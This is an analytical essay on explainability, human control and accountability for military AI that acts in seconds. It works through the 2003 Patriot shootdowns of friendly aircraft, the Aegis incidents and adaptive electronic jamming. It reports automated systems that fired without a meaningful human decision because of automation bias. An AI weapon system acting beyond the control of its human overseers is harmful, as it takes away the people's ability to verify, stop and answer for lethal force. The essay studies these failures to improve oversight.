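# Explainability and individual accountability in military AI that acts in seconds

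## What the rules require and how little time an engagement can leave

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect threats, propose targets, guide weapons and jam enemy radio and radar. Some of this happens too fast for a person to follow. A ship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, a drone may fly the last stretch to its target after losing its radio link, and software may list targets faster than a headquarters can check them. A machine-speed engagement is any attack or countermeasure whose steps, from detection to effect, run faster than a person can review each one. Much of the public argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the International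 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding agreement on such weapons in August 2026.

People who write about these systems tend to ask that an attack be lawful, that someone can explain it, and that someone answers for it. An attack can easily meet one of these requirements and fail another. A soldier with a rifle can commit a crime whose explanation is obvious. A guided weapon can hit a lawful target for reasons its makers cannot reconstruct. An army can work out exactly why its software mistook a bus for a troop carrier, publish the finding, and still hold nobody accountable.

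### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central text on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the basic rules on attacks are also customary law and bind states that are not parties to it.

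Article 48 contains the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. An anti-ship missile flying at a warship is a military objective wherever it appears, so engineers and lawyers can settle its status years ahead, leaving only the question of whether the radar has detected such a missile. A lorry is harder to classify in advance because, under article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Someone therefore has to judge the particular lorry at that time. Where there is doubt, the treaty presumes that a person is a civilian and that a house or a school has no military use.

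The proportionality rule in article 51 forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. It depends on the particular attack more than any other rule does, because both the harm and the advantage change with place and time. For example, firing the same interceptor at the same kind of missile drops debris into water over open sea but may kill people over a suburb.

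Under article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. Most of this happens during planning. But the article also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and this duty lasts until the last moment at which anyone can stop the weapon. The treaty specifies who must verify the target but not to whom a mistake must become apparent. If a gun fires four seconds after its radar picks up a track, the mistake may not become apparent to anyone.

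When a ship is under fire, a check there is no time for can fairly be considered not feasible, so omitting it breaks no rule. That reading is much weaker when the attacker chose the tempo, because the duty also falls on planners, and a slower procedure may have been feasible for them. The rules also apply to defensive action, because article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary in offence or in defence, though for operations at sea or in the air article 57 refers to reasonable precautions.

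Unlike these rules, Article 36 requires a judgement about a weapon in general. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers make this judgement at a desk, and however thorough the review, it cannot settle whether a particular attack was proportionate. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan notes that even states outside the treaty often carry out similar reviews, but he doubts that a single review means much for software that keeps changing. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, dated April 2025, calls for a fresh review whenever a modification alters what a system does. It would also extend reviews to decision-support systems, the software that proposes targets or plans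 for a person to approve.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations about attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, and that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use a system, never on the system itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal controls on autonomous software, describes the same duties for each attack and notes that a military system may act faster than its commander can intervene. If a person must judge proportionality for each attack but the attack ends before they can do so, the judgement was either made earlier, based on what the commander could foresee, or not made at all.

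### Who wants an explanation, and when

Explainability is the degree to which a person can get true and usable reasons for a system's output. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares the definitions that software engineers use and proposes a combined one, in which an explanation is information that helps a certain kind of person understand some matter, in a given context and with a given goal. A claim that a weapon is or isn't explainable must therefore specify the person and the purpose. For weapons, who that person is depends on how much time is available.

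Before a system is used, explanations of it are mainly for testers and lawyers. They want to know what the sensors detect, what counts as a target, how often the system errs, and whether smoke, snow or a decoy makes it err more. They have weeks or months, and they can rerun the system many times with one input changed. Technical explanations of how a model works internally help most at this stage, because their readers can fix the problems they find.

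An operator in the middle of an engagement wants to know only whether a track is hostile and whether the machine can be trusted about it now. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, separates explanation, which looks back at what the machine did, from display transparency, which gives a live view of what it is doing. She considers the live view arguably more valuable in operations, and warns that explanation tools can add to an operator's workload when there is little time to read them. Her example is a screen that gives an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. That figure is only a partial answer, because the operator still has to decide within seconds whether 87 per cent is enough to fire and what the other 13 per cent might be.

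After an engagement, investigators want to know why the system produced a particular output about a particular target, and what the people around it saw and knew. They have more time than the operators did, but they may lack data if no one arranged to keep it.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a similar division in civilian workplaces. In some, the system is reliable enough at routine tasks that explanations matter only in testing. In others, staff need time set aside to consider the explanations, and in a third group the firm must document them to justify its decisions. A ship's crew under attack cannot schedule time to consider explanations the way a factory can.

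How much the operator needs to understand is in dispute. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a human user cannot understand, predict and explain. It regards such weapons as indiscriminate by nature because the user has no real control over their effects. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability mainly helps designers and troubleshooters. He notes that many autonomous weapons in service contain little or no AI, and that a close-in gun that defends against missiles relies mainly on the speed and heading of approaching objects. In his view, the gun's crew needs to know when it will work and when it won't, but not why.

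The two positions overlap, because a good training course would cover most of what the ICRC wants a user to understand (the sensors, the target profile, the likely effects, the risk of error). They differ on machine learning too complex for anyone to follow, which Wood would accept if its human partners could reliably predict its behaviour. Wood's argument is stronger in practice for an engagement of a few seconds, because an operator can act on a prediction learned in training but can't use a causal account that takes a minute to read. However, the prediction holds only while the battlefield resembles the test range, and the ICRC observes that the enemy keeps changing its behaviour to avoid being predictable.

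### Why a log is not accountability

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards, from logs and data, what a system and its operators did. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or state to answer for an act and bear its consequences. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, complains that discussions of military AI keep confusing the two. He describes a trace as a forensic record and accountability as a moral and legal condition that attaches to a human being. Human decisions under fire, he adds, have always been opaque because of fear and bad memory, and a system that records what information it used and which options it rejected may leave a better trail than any officer could.

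Suppose a log shows that the software classed a vehicle as hostile at 14:03:07, an operator pressed a key at 14:03:11, and the vehicle exploded at 14:03:30. The vehicle turns out to have been a civilian bus. The log does not show whether anyone had told the operator that the software was known to misclassify buses, whether checking for buses was the operator's job or the intelligence cell's, or who decided that four seconds was a reasonable time to look.

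Investigators need those facts. Just Security's *Investigating misconduct in war is already difficult* separates collecting evidence, which digital records may make easier, from assessing it, which AI may make harder. Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation. An investigator has to decide whether the harm was a foreseen and permissible risk, something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or something people could have foreseen and prevented. The answer depends on what the users knew or had reason to know, and on who was supposed to know what. With weapons that people program in advance, engineers, testers and several layers of command may have made the relevant choices months earlier. The fault may also be collective, as when a force trains its crews badly or tests too little, and a search for one guilty individual can miss it.

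Some of this can be recorded if somebody plans for it. Khachatryan proposes writing a responsibility matrix into each system's logs, tying every stage from data collection to field use to identifiable people or teams. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), which deals with civilian institutions such as hospitals, sets a stricter standard by requiring the record to capture the reasoning as it happens, rather than accepting an audit trail assembled from logs afterwards. Either measure would help with individual attribution, which means linking an engagement, or a defined class of engagements, to a named person responsible for it. Even when a log names people, an authority must be willing to call them in.

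States have agreed that machines cannot be accountable for violations of humanitarian law, but *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) notes that they have left open how accountability would work in practice. Many writers fear a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Filler denies that the technology creates one. He argues that any gap results from a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution, since whoever authorises a weapon answers for it, just as a ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while she is asleep. His argument is persuasive about military command, where a navy can relieve the captain without proving what was in her mind, but a criminal conviction usually requires that proof.

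One of the softer standards is a Political Declaration on military AI, endorsed by a number of governments, under which commanders should exercise appropriate care. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making conscious decisions that fit the context, informed by training on the system and knowledge of the target and its surroundings. Such decisions take time, and for some engagements one can calculate how much time is available.

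### The time budget

The decision window is the time between a system's detection or recommendation and the last moment at which a person can still change the outcome. For a defender facing an incoming missile it comes from simple arithmetic:

decision window = (detection range − last useful intercept range) / closing speed − system delay

The last useful intercept range is the distance inside which a hit comes too late to protect the ship or base. System delay is the time the machinery takes to confirm the track, compute a shot, launch the interceptor, and fly it to the meeting point.

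If a radar detects a missile at 25 km, the last useful intercept is at 5 km, and the system delay is 10 seconds, the crew's time depends on how fast the missile covers the 20 km in between. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile takes about 67 seconds, which leaves the crew about 57. At 1,000 metres per second it takes 20 seconds, which leaves the crew 10.

| Closing speed | Detection to last useful intercept | Decision window |
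|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 67 s | 57 s |
| 680 m/s (about Mach 2) | 29 s | 19 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 20 s | 10 s |
| 2,000 m/s | 10 s | none |

These values are not unusual. A sea-skimming missile stays hidden below the horizon until it is a few tens of kilometres away. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, lists anti-ship cruise missile speeds from Mach 0.9 to above Mach 2 and puts the time from first detection to engagement at less than a minute.

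System delay matters far more at short range. In a worked example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a missile at Mach 1, detected 56 km out, covers 3.43 km, a small part of that distance, while the defending system takes 10 seconds to react. In the example above, the 1,000 m/s missile covers 10 km in the same 10 seconds, half the distance the defender had. Cutting the delay to 5 seconds would increase the time left to engage the slow missile by less than a tenth, and the fast one by half. This is why there has long been pressure to automate. Ousborne (1993), writing on ship defence at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, already called more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control essential to shorten reaction time.

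The formula gives the maximum time available. Within those 10 seconds, the operator must notice the alarm, read the screen, decide and reach the control. Missiles can also arrive together. If four come in at once at 1,000 metres per second and one person must consider them in turn, that leaves two and a half seconds for each.

When software proposes a building to bomb, whether next week or this afternoon, the attacker decides how much time there is to review the proposal. That time shrinks when commanders want more strikes or assign fewer people to check them. According to Khachatryan, targeting algorithms have cut decision cycles from days to minutes and sometimes seconds. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* warns that recommendations at this speed and scale may reduce the human user to a rubber stamp. The ICRC recommends what soldiers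 call tactical patience, which here means deliberately slowing down at certain points to allow time for thought. A commander choosing targets from a list can often do that, but the crew facing the fast missile cannot. Any standard that treats the two alike will be too lax for the commander or impossible for the crew to meet.

### In the loop and on the loop

Militaries describe the human role by its place in a decision loop, using terms that Bode (2025) sets out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. With a human in the loop, the system waits until a person authorises the release of force. With a human on the loop, the system can detect and fire on targets by itself while a supervisor watches, perhaps with only a time-limited veto. With a human off the loop, the system runs from identification to attack without human involvement or oversight. *Governed Reasoning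 for Institutional AI* makes much the same distinction for civilian institutions, between a system whose outputs people can override and one that cannot take certain actions until a person has exercised judgement.

If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does. As the decision window shrinks towards zero, a crew in the loop runs out of time to approve a shot and the missile hits the ship. With a crew on the loop, the ship fires before anyone has looked at the target, which may be a missile or an airliner. Navies and air-defence units under threat have an obvious reason to prefer the second risk. United States policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, a phrase that fits either arrangement.

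Bode warns that a person placed in the loop at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, because the rule requiring their presence doesn't address what they can see, what skills they have or how the machine steers their attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, worsens under stress. An operator who approves every recommendation within four seconds is formally in the loop but may exercise less control than an alert supervisor who is only on the loop.

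One therefore learns rather little from the label on a control arrangement. It is better to ask of each case how much time there was, who decided what, what anyone could explain and to whom, and who answered for the result. In the case of the 1,000 m/s missile, with a supervisor on the loop, there were 10 seconds. The designers who set the firing criteria and the captain who switched the system to automatic decided nearly everything, and the supervisor decided only whether to press stop. Testers could have explained the system's error rates beforehand and investigators could reconstruct the track afterwards, but during the engagement the supervisor had only a speed, a heading and a countdown. Who answered for the result would depend largely on whether the navy had named someone responsible for the engagement before the missile came over the horizon.

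## Air defence: the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. A British Tornado bomber was shot down on 22 March, killing its two-man crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Both times the software wrongly reported an incoming missile, and the soldiers believed the report.

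### Two modes of fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its crew can run it in semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, or in automatic mode, with the operator only on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and letting one warhead through could have killed millions, so the system was biased towards shooting. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, but its software kept that bias, according to Breaking Defense.

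Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Early studies, some of them his, found the firing algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 it issued guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews facing Iraqi Scuds switched to automatic because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part directly. The Army was pleased with the results and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, to no effect. After 2003, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

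In Iraq the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot crews engaged all nine, and none caused damage. In the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

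Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, a rate so low that a test programme could easily miss the fault. But the crews fired at only eleven targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. When a battery was about to fire, the chance that its target was friendly was therefore about one in five, though this estimate rests on very few cases. The board noted that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack but much less sense when many friendly aircraft are flying.

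### The Tornado

The fullest account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet.

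A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew launched. The target was a friendly aircraft, and both airmen aboard died instantly, without having tried to eject.

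The checks that should have protected the Tornado's crew each failed for a different reason. The computer's firing criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards the base. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

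Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board said about one minute. A policy paper by ARI, an American advocacy group, says the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, and uses the shootdowns to support its proposal for a five-second minimum for human review. ARI cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars* for the figure, but the book does not contain it. The closest passage is a general's description of Patriot duty as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Ten seconds also seems too short for the crew to see the symbol, query the aircraft, decide and launch, and for the interceptor to reach the aircraft. The British board's figure is much better supported, since the board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries.

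The crew had a minute, which was long enough to check again, but they had little to check beyond the symbol and the missing reply. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, and the Army had taught them to react quickly and engage early. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have allowed it to destroy the radar and kill them.

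### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check each target before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Breaking Defense describes this as taking the Patriots off automatic fire, which was the intended effect, but the software setting had not changed. This mattered because what the system did next depended on both settings.

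| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | Shot only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No shot | Shot unless an operator stops it |

With the software in automatic mode, only the launchers' standby status kept the system from firing, so anyone who readied the launchers, for whatever reason, also allowed it to fire.

Two days after the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. US Central Command, which ran the war, later released a summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which also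 recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile too and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory, or "ghost track". Two batteries' reports of the same missile were therefore not independent, and should have been given less weight, because the second radar may have helped create the track it appeared to confirm.

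In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become available fired.

According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, so an identifiable officer decided to fire, based on bad information. In Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire. The two may describe the same event, since Hawley says the order amounted to an order to engage, and an investigator could easily have recorded it as one. Hawley is more specific about the mechanism and worked on the Army's study of what had gone wrong, but he was writing fourteen years later and plainly sympathised with the crews. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation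 found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not say which ones.

Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they were engaging an aircraft. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which steers by its own seeker in the last part of its flight. It flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. If that is right, a person at headquarters who carefully reviewed the target would have seen a missile track, and could not have discovered White's aircraft without another source to compare it with.

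The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. This put a person back in charge but made the batteries nearly useless for their main job of stopping ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came, so the arrangement was never tested. It was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

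### What investigators could explain

Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written. According to ARI, a given input to older systems like this produces a given output, and engineers can trace why. In the Tornado case, this let the British board explain more than most accident inquiries do. The board could name the criteria the aircraft had met, say why they were too broad, and state that a single encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

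The F/A-18 shootdown was harder to explain, although the software was of the same kind. Interference between radars caused the false track, and nobody could have found that by reading the firing rules alone. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of failure in the friendly-fire incidents. Central Command took 20 months to release even a summary, which did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a missile. The board's full report is classified. Written rules can therefore help explain the software's output, provided someone has also recorded its inputs and is willing to publish the findings.

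Some of the explanation was known before the war but had not reached the operators who needed it. *Machine Failing* reports that operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Months earlier, a tester could have warned the crew that shot down the Tornado that a missile symbol on their screen might be an aircraft.

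### Who answered for it

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that no one had been charged or disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but faulted the rules for not being robust enough to stop a crew from treating a friendly aircraft as a missile.

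In the F/A-18 case, an Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. A Patriot operator can abort the interceptor in flight, so there was still a little time to decide after the missile left the launcher. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. He wrote that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation probably had little effect. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

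Neither case was much of a test of the law on attacks. The rules of distinction and proportionality protect civilians, and the dead were aircrew on the same side, so the Army could treat the shootdowns as a matter of discipline and safety. If either aircraft had been an airliner, investigators would have had to ask whether everything feasible had been done to verify the target, and the missing codes and unaddressed test results would have looked much worse.

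It is also hard to say whom a fairer process would have held accountable. Hawley and a colleague, quoted in *Machine Failing*, traced the operators' failures to decisions made years earlier by software engineers, testers, trainers, unit commanders and others. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The contractor, Raytheon, built to a specification, and soldiers tried the product only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. This explains the accidents better than one director's carelessness does, but it spreads responsibility across so many people that a disciplinary board would not know where to begin.

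### Ships that fire by themselves

Navies have used automatic defences for decades, mostly without firing on friendly forces. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for fast incoming objects, tracks them and fires without further approval. Aegis, a much larger system, connects a warship's radar to its long-range missiles and can also run from tracking to launch without human action. People normally choose the mode and firing conditions for both systems, then monitor them.

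Organisations can run similar systems very differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can either build in automation bias or reduce it. It adds that a force that works to reduce this bias can still have accidents.

In the worst accident involving Aegis, people made the decision to fire. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking warplane. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, which is a long time by the standards of air defence. *Machine Failing* gives one reconstruction of the error, in which the system automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was coming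 in to land. When the crew asked about the old number, they got the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Nothing on the screen warned them of the change, so they spent part of the four minutes working from false information.

A similar failure occurred on 21 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed its target, whose crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet it hit as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni force then attacking American ships.

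The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the details. The data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had been breaking down for weeks. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a hold on fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, although someone had by then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

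More than twenty years after the Tornado shootdown, IFF had failed again and a crew had again lost the shared picture of the sky, but the aftermath was different. The investigation found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, and the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The fleet commander wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk building up in the strike group. The public version of the report redacts many conclusions, including other measures against individuals, and Air Force Times reports that some aircrew had complained of a lack of accountability. Still, the Navy had a named captain and a decision it could call unreasonable, whereas after the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 the Army had only an order to get ready.

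Recent losses in the war with Iran show that pilots also shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake, so not every such loss can be blamed on automation. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 in early December.

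### Whether the operator's control is real

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examine air defence cases including the Patriot shootdowns and the downing of three airliners: the one the Vincennes hit, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. They argue that decades of adding automatic functions have made it normal for operators to approve what the machine proposes, so that human control remains in doctrine but means little in specific decisions to use force. For control to be real, they say, operators must understand how the system selects targets and what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's output.

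The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three counts. Their training had not covered false alarms, they lacked a proper link to headquarters, and the Army had taught them to trust the machine. Hawley, writing from inside the Army, reaches a similar view. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but he says nobody ever clearly defined the requirement and officials considered it met if anyone at all was at the control station. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

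Hawley also doubts the Defense Science Board's remedy, which was to give operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to match. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within a minute, and Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them so little time and information. The stronger evidence seems to support the sceptics, although the Tornado case shows that a crew who knew about the fault and were willing to wait might have needed no special skill to avoid the shootdown.

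One legal reply to Bode and Watts is that the law does not require a person to look at each incoming missile, and that people have already exercised judgement by defining what counts as a target and deciding when and where to switch the system to automatic. On this view, the operator's small role in the final seconds is not a defect, because the important choices are narrow and people made them earlier. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation, since crews trying to approve each shot could be overwhelmed.

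This argument is good for a Phalanx gun on the open sea, where very little that is friendly or civilian flies low and fast straight at a warship, but it is weaker for Patriot in 2003. Anti-radiation missiles are a narrow class of target in law, but the computer's criteria for identifying them were broad enough to include a returning bomber, and the Army operated the system under some of the busiest airspace in the world. The British board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the Tornado might have flown a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

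The Army has probably not done enough since then to fix these problems. Hawley credits it with adding oversight to firing decisions and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when something unexpected happened.

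## Electronic warfare: jamming that adapts faster than anyone can watch

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. An adaptive jammer could detect a signal, respond to it and change its response thousands of times in that period. Electronic warfare is the use of radio waves and other electromagnetic energy to find, deceive or disrupt an enemy's equipment, mostly its radars and radios. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, an introduction for engineers, Haigh (2026) explains that a radar receives echoes of its own signals, while a radio receives signals sent by another transmitter. A jammer interferes with either by transmitting on the frequency the receiver is tuned to.

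The simplest jammer floods a band with noise. Bronk (2025), in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*, notes that a powerful radar can "burn through" noise, especially at close range, so a fighter with little power to spare needs a signal tailored to the particular radar. The fighter may record the radar's pulse and send back an altered copy, which makes the aircraft appear at the wrong distance. Spoofing similarly uses false signals to make a satellite navigation receiver calculate the wrong position.

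An air force has to know a radar to tailor a signal against it, so it keeps a threat library, a database of the frequencies, pulse patterns and power levels of enemy equipment, and loads extracts onto its aircraft. An entry used to stay useful for some time, but Bronk reports that Russian and Chinese forces now regularly change their radars' signals through a simple USB connection. Library updates have become faster too. According to Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, a US Air Force wing that used to send them out quarterly can now update more than 30 systems within three hours. But that doesn't help a pilot who is already in range of an unfamiliar radar. Haigh, quoted in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, says this can be lethal in less than a minute.

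### The learning loop

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran two programmes to let jammers generate their own responses. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) dealt with radio communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) dealt with radars. DARPA wanted ARC to isolate an unknown radar signal, infer the threat, compose and transmit a countermeasure, and assess the effect. A learning jammer then uses the result to improve its next response.

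| Step | What the system does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Picks one signal out of the hostile, friendly and neutral ones | Milliseconds or less |
| Classify | Matches the emitter to a known type, or estimates what an unknown one is doing | Seconds or less |
| Choose or compose | Selects a stored waveform (the shape of the transmitted signal) or builds a new one | Milliseconds or less |
| Transmit | Sends the waveform | Microseconds for a copied pulse, longer for noise |
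| Measure | Watches how the enemy's transmissions change | Seconds or less, if the enemy reacts |
| Update | Revises its estimate of what works | Seconds or less |

Haigh gives a timescale of milliseconds or faster for observing and deciding, and seconds or faster for assessment and learning during a mission. A radar calculates distance by multiplying the speed of light by the echo's delay and dividing by two, so to appear 300 metres farther away, a jammer must return its copy of the pulse two microseconds after the real echo.

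The measuring step is the least certain, since the jammer can't detect what the enemy's screen shows. If the radar changes frequency, the jamming may have worked, or the radar may have been about to change anyway. Haigh illustrates the difficulty with an example of nine countermeasures in six environments, where the system has measured only a few of the combinations directly and estimates the rest. Someone who later asks why the system used a certain waveform may learn only that the waveform had the highest predicted score, based on a handful of observations.

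The enemy's equipment may also be learning. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies radars that learn which frequencies to use against an intelligent jammer. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a radio that learns to vary its channel, power and modulation against a jammer that reacts to it. When both sides adapt, the waveform at any moment depends on a long exchange between them that nobody could have specified in advance.

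DARPA's contractors had parts of this working a decade ago. Lockheed Martin (2016) reported that BLADE had countered new communication threats in airborne tests "in minutes, not months". Those minutes covered the whole process of dealing with a new threat, which takes far longer than one pass through the loop. Breaking Defense (2016) quoted BAE Systems as saying that ARC had adapted to advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment.

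### What is flying now

In their 2026 announcements, manufacturers use "autonomous" rather freely. In April, L3Harris (2026), an American defence contractor, described a US Army experiment in which several drones located and jammed radio emitters, but did not say whether a person approved the jamming. In July, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test that ran without human intervention, but the response it described was to reroute other drones around the threat.

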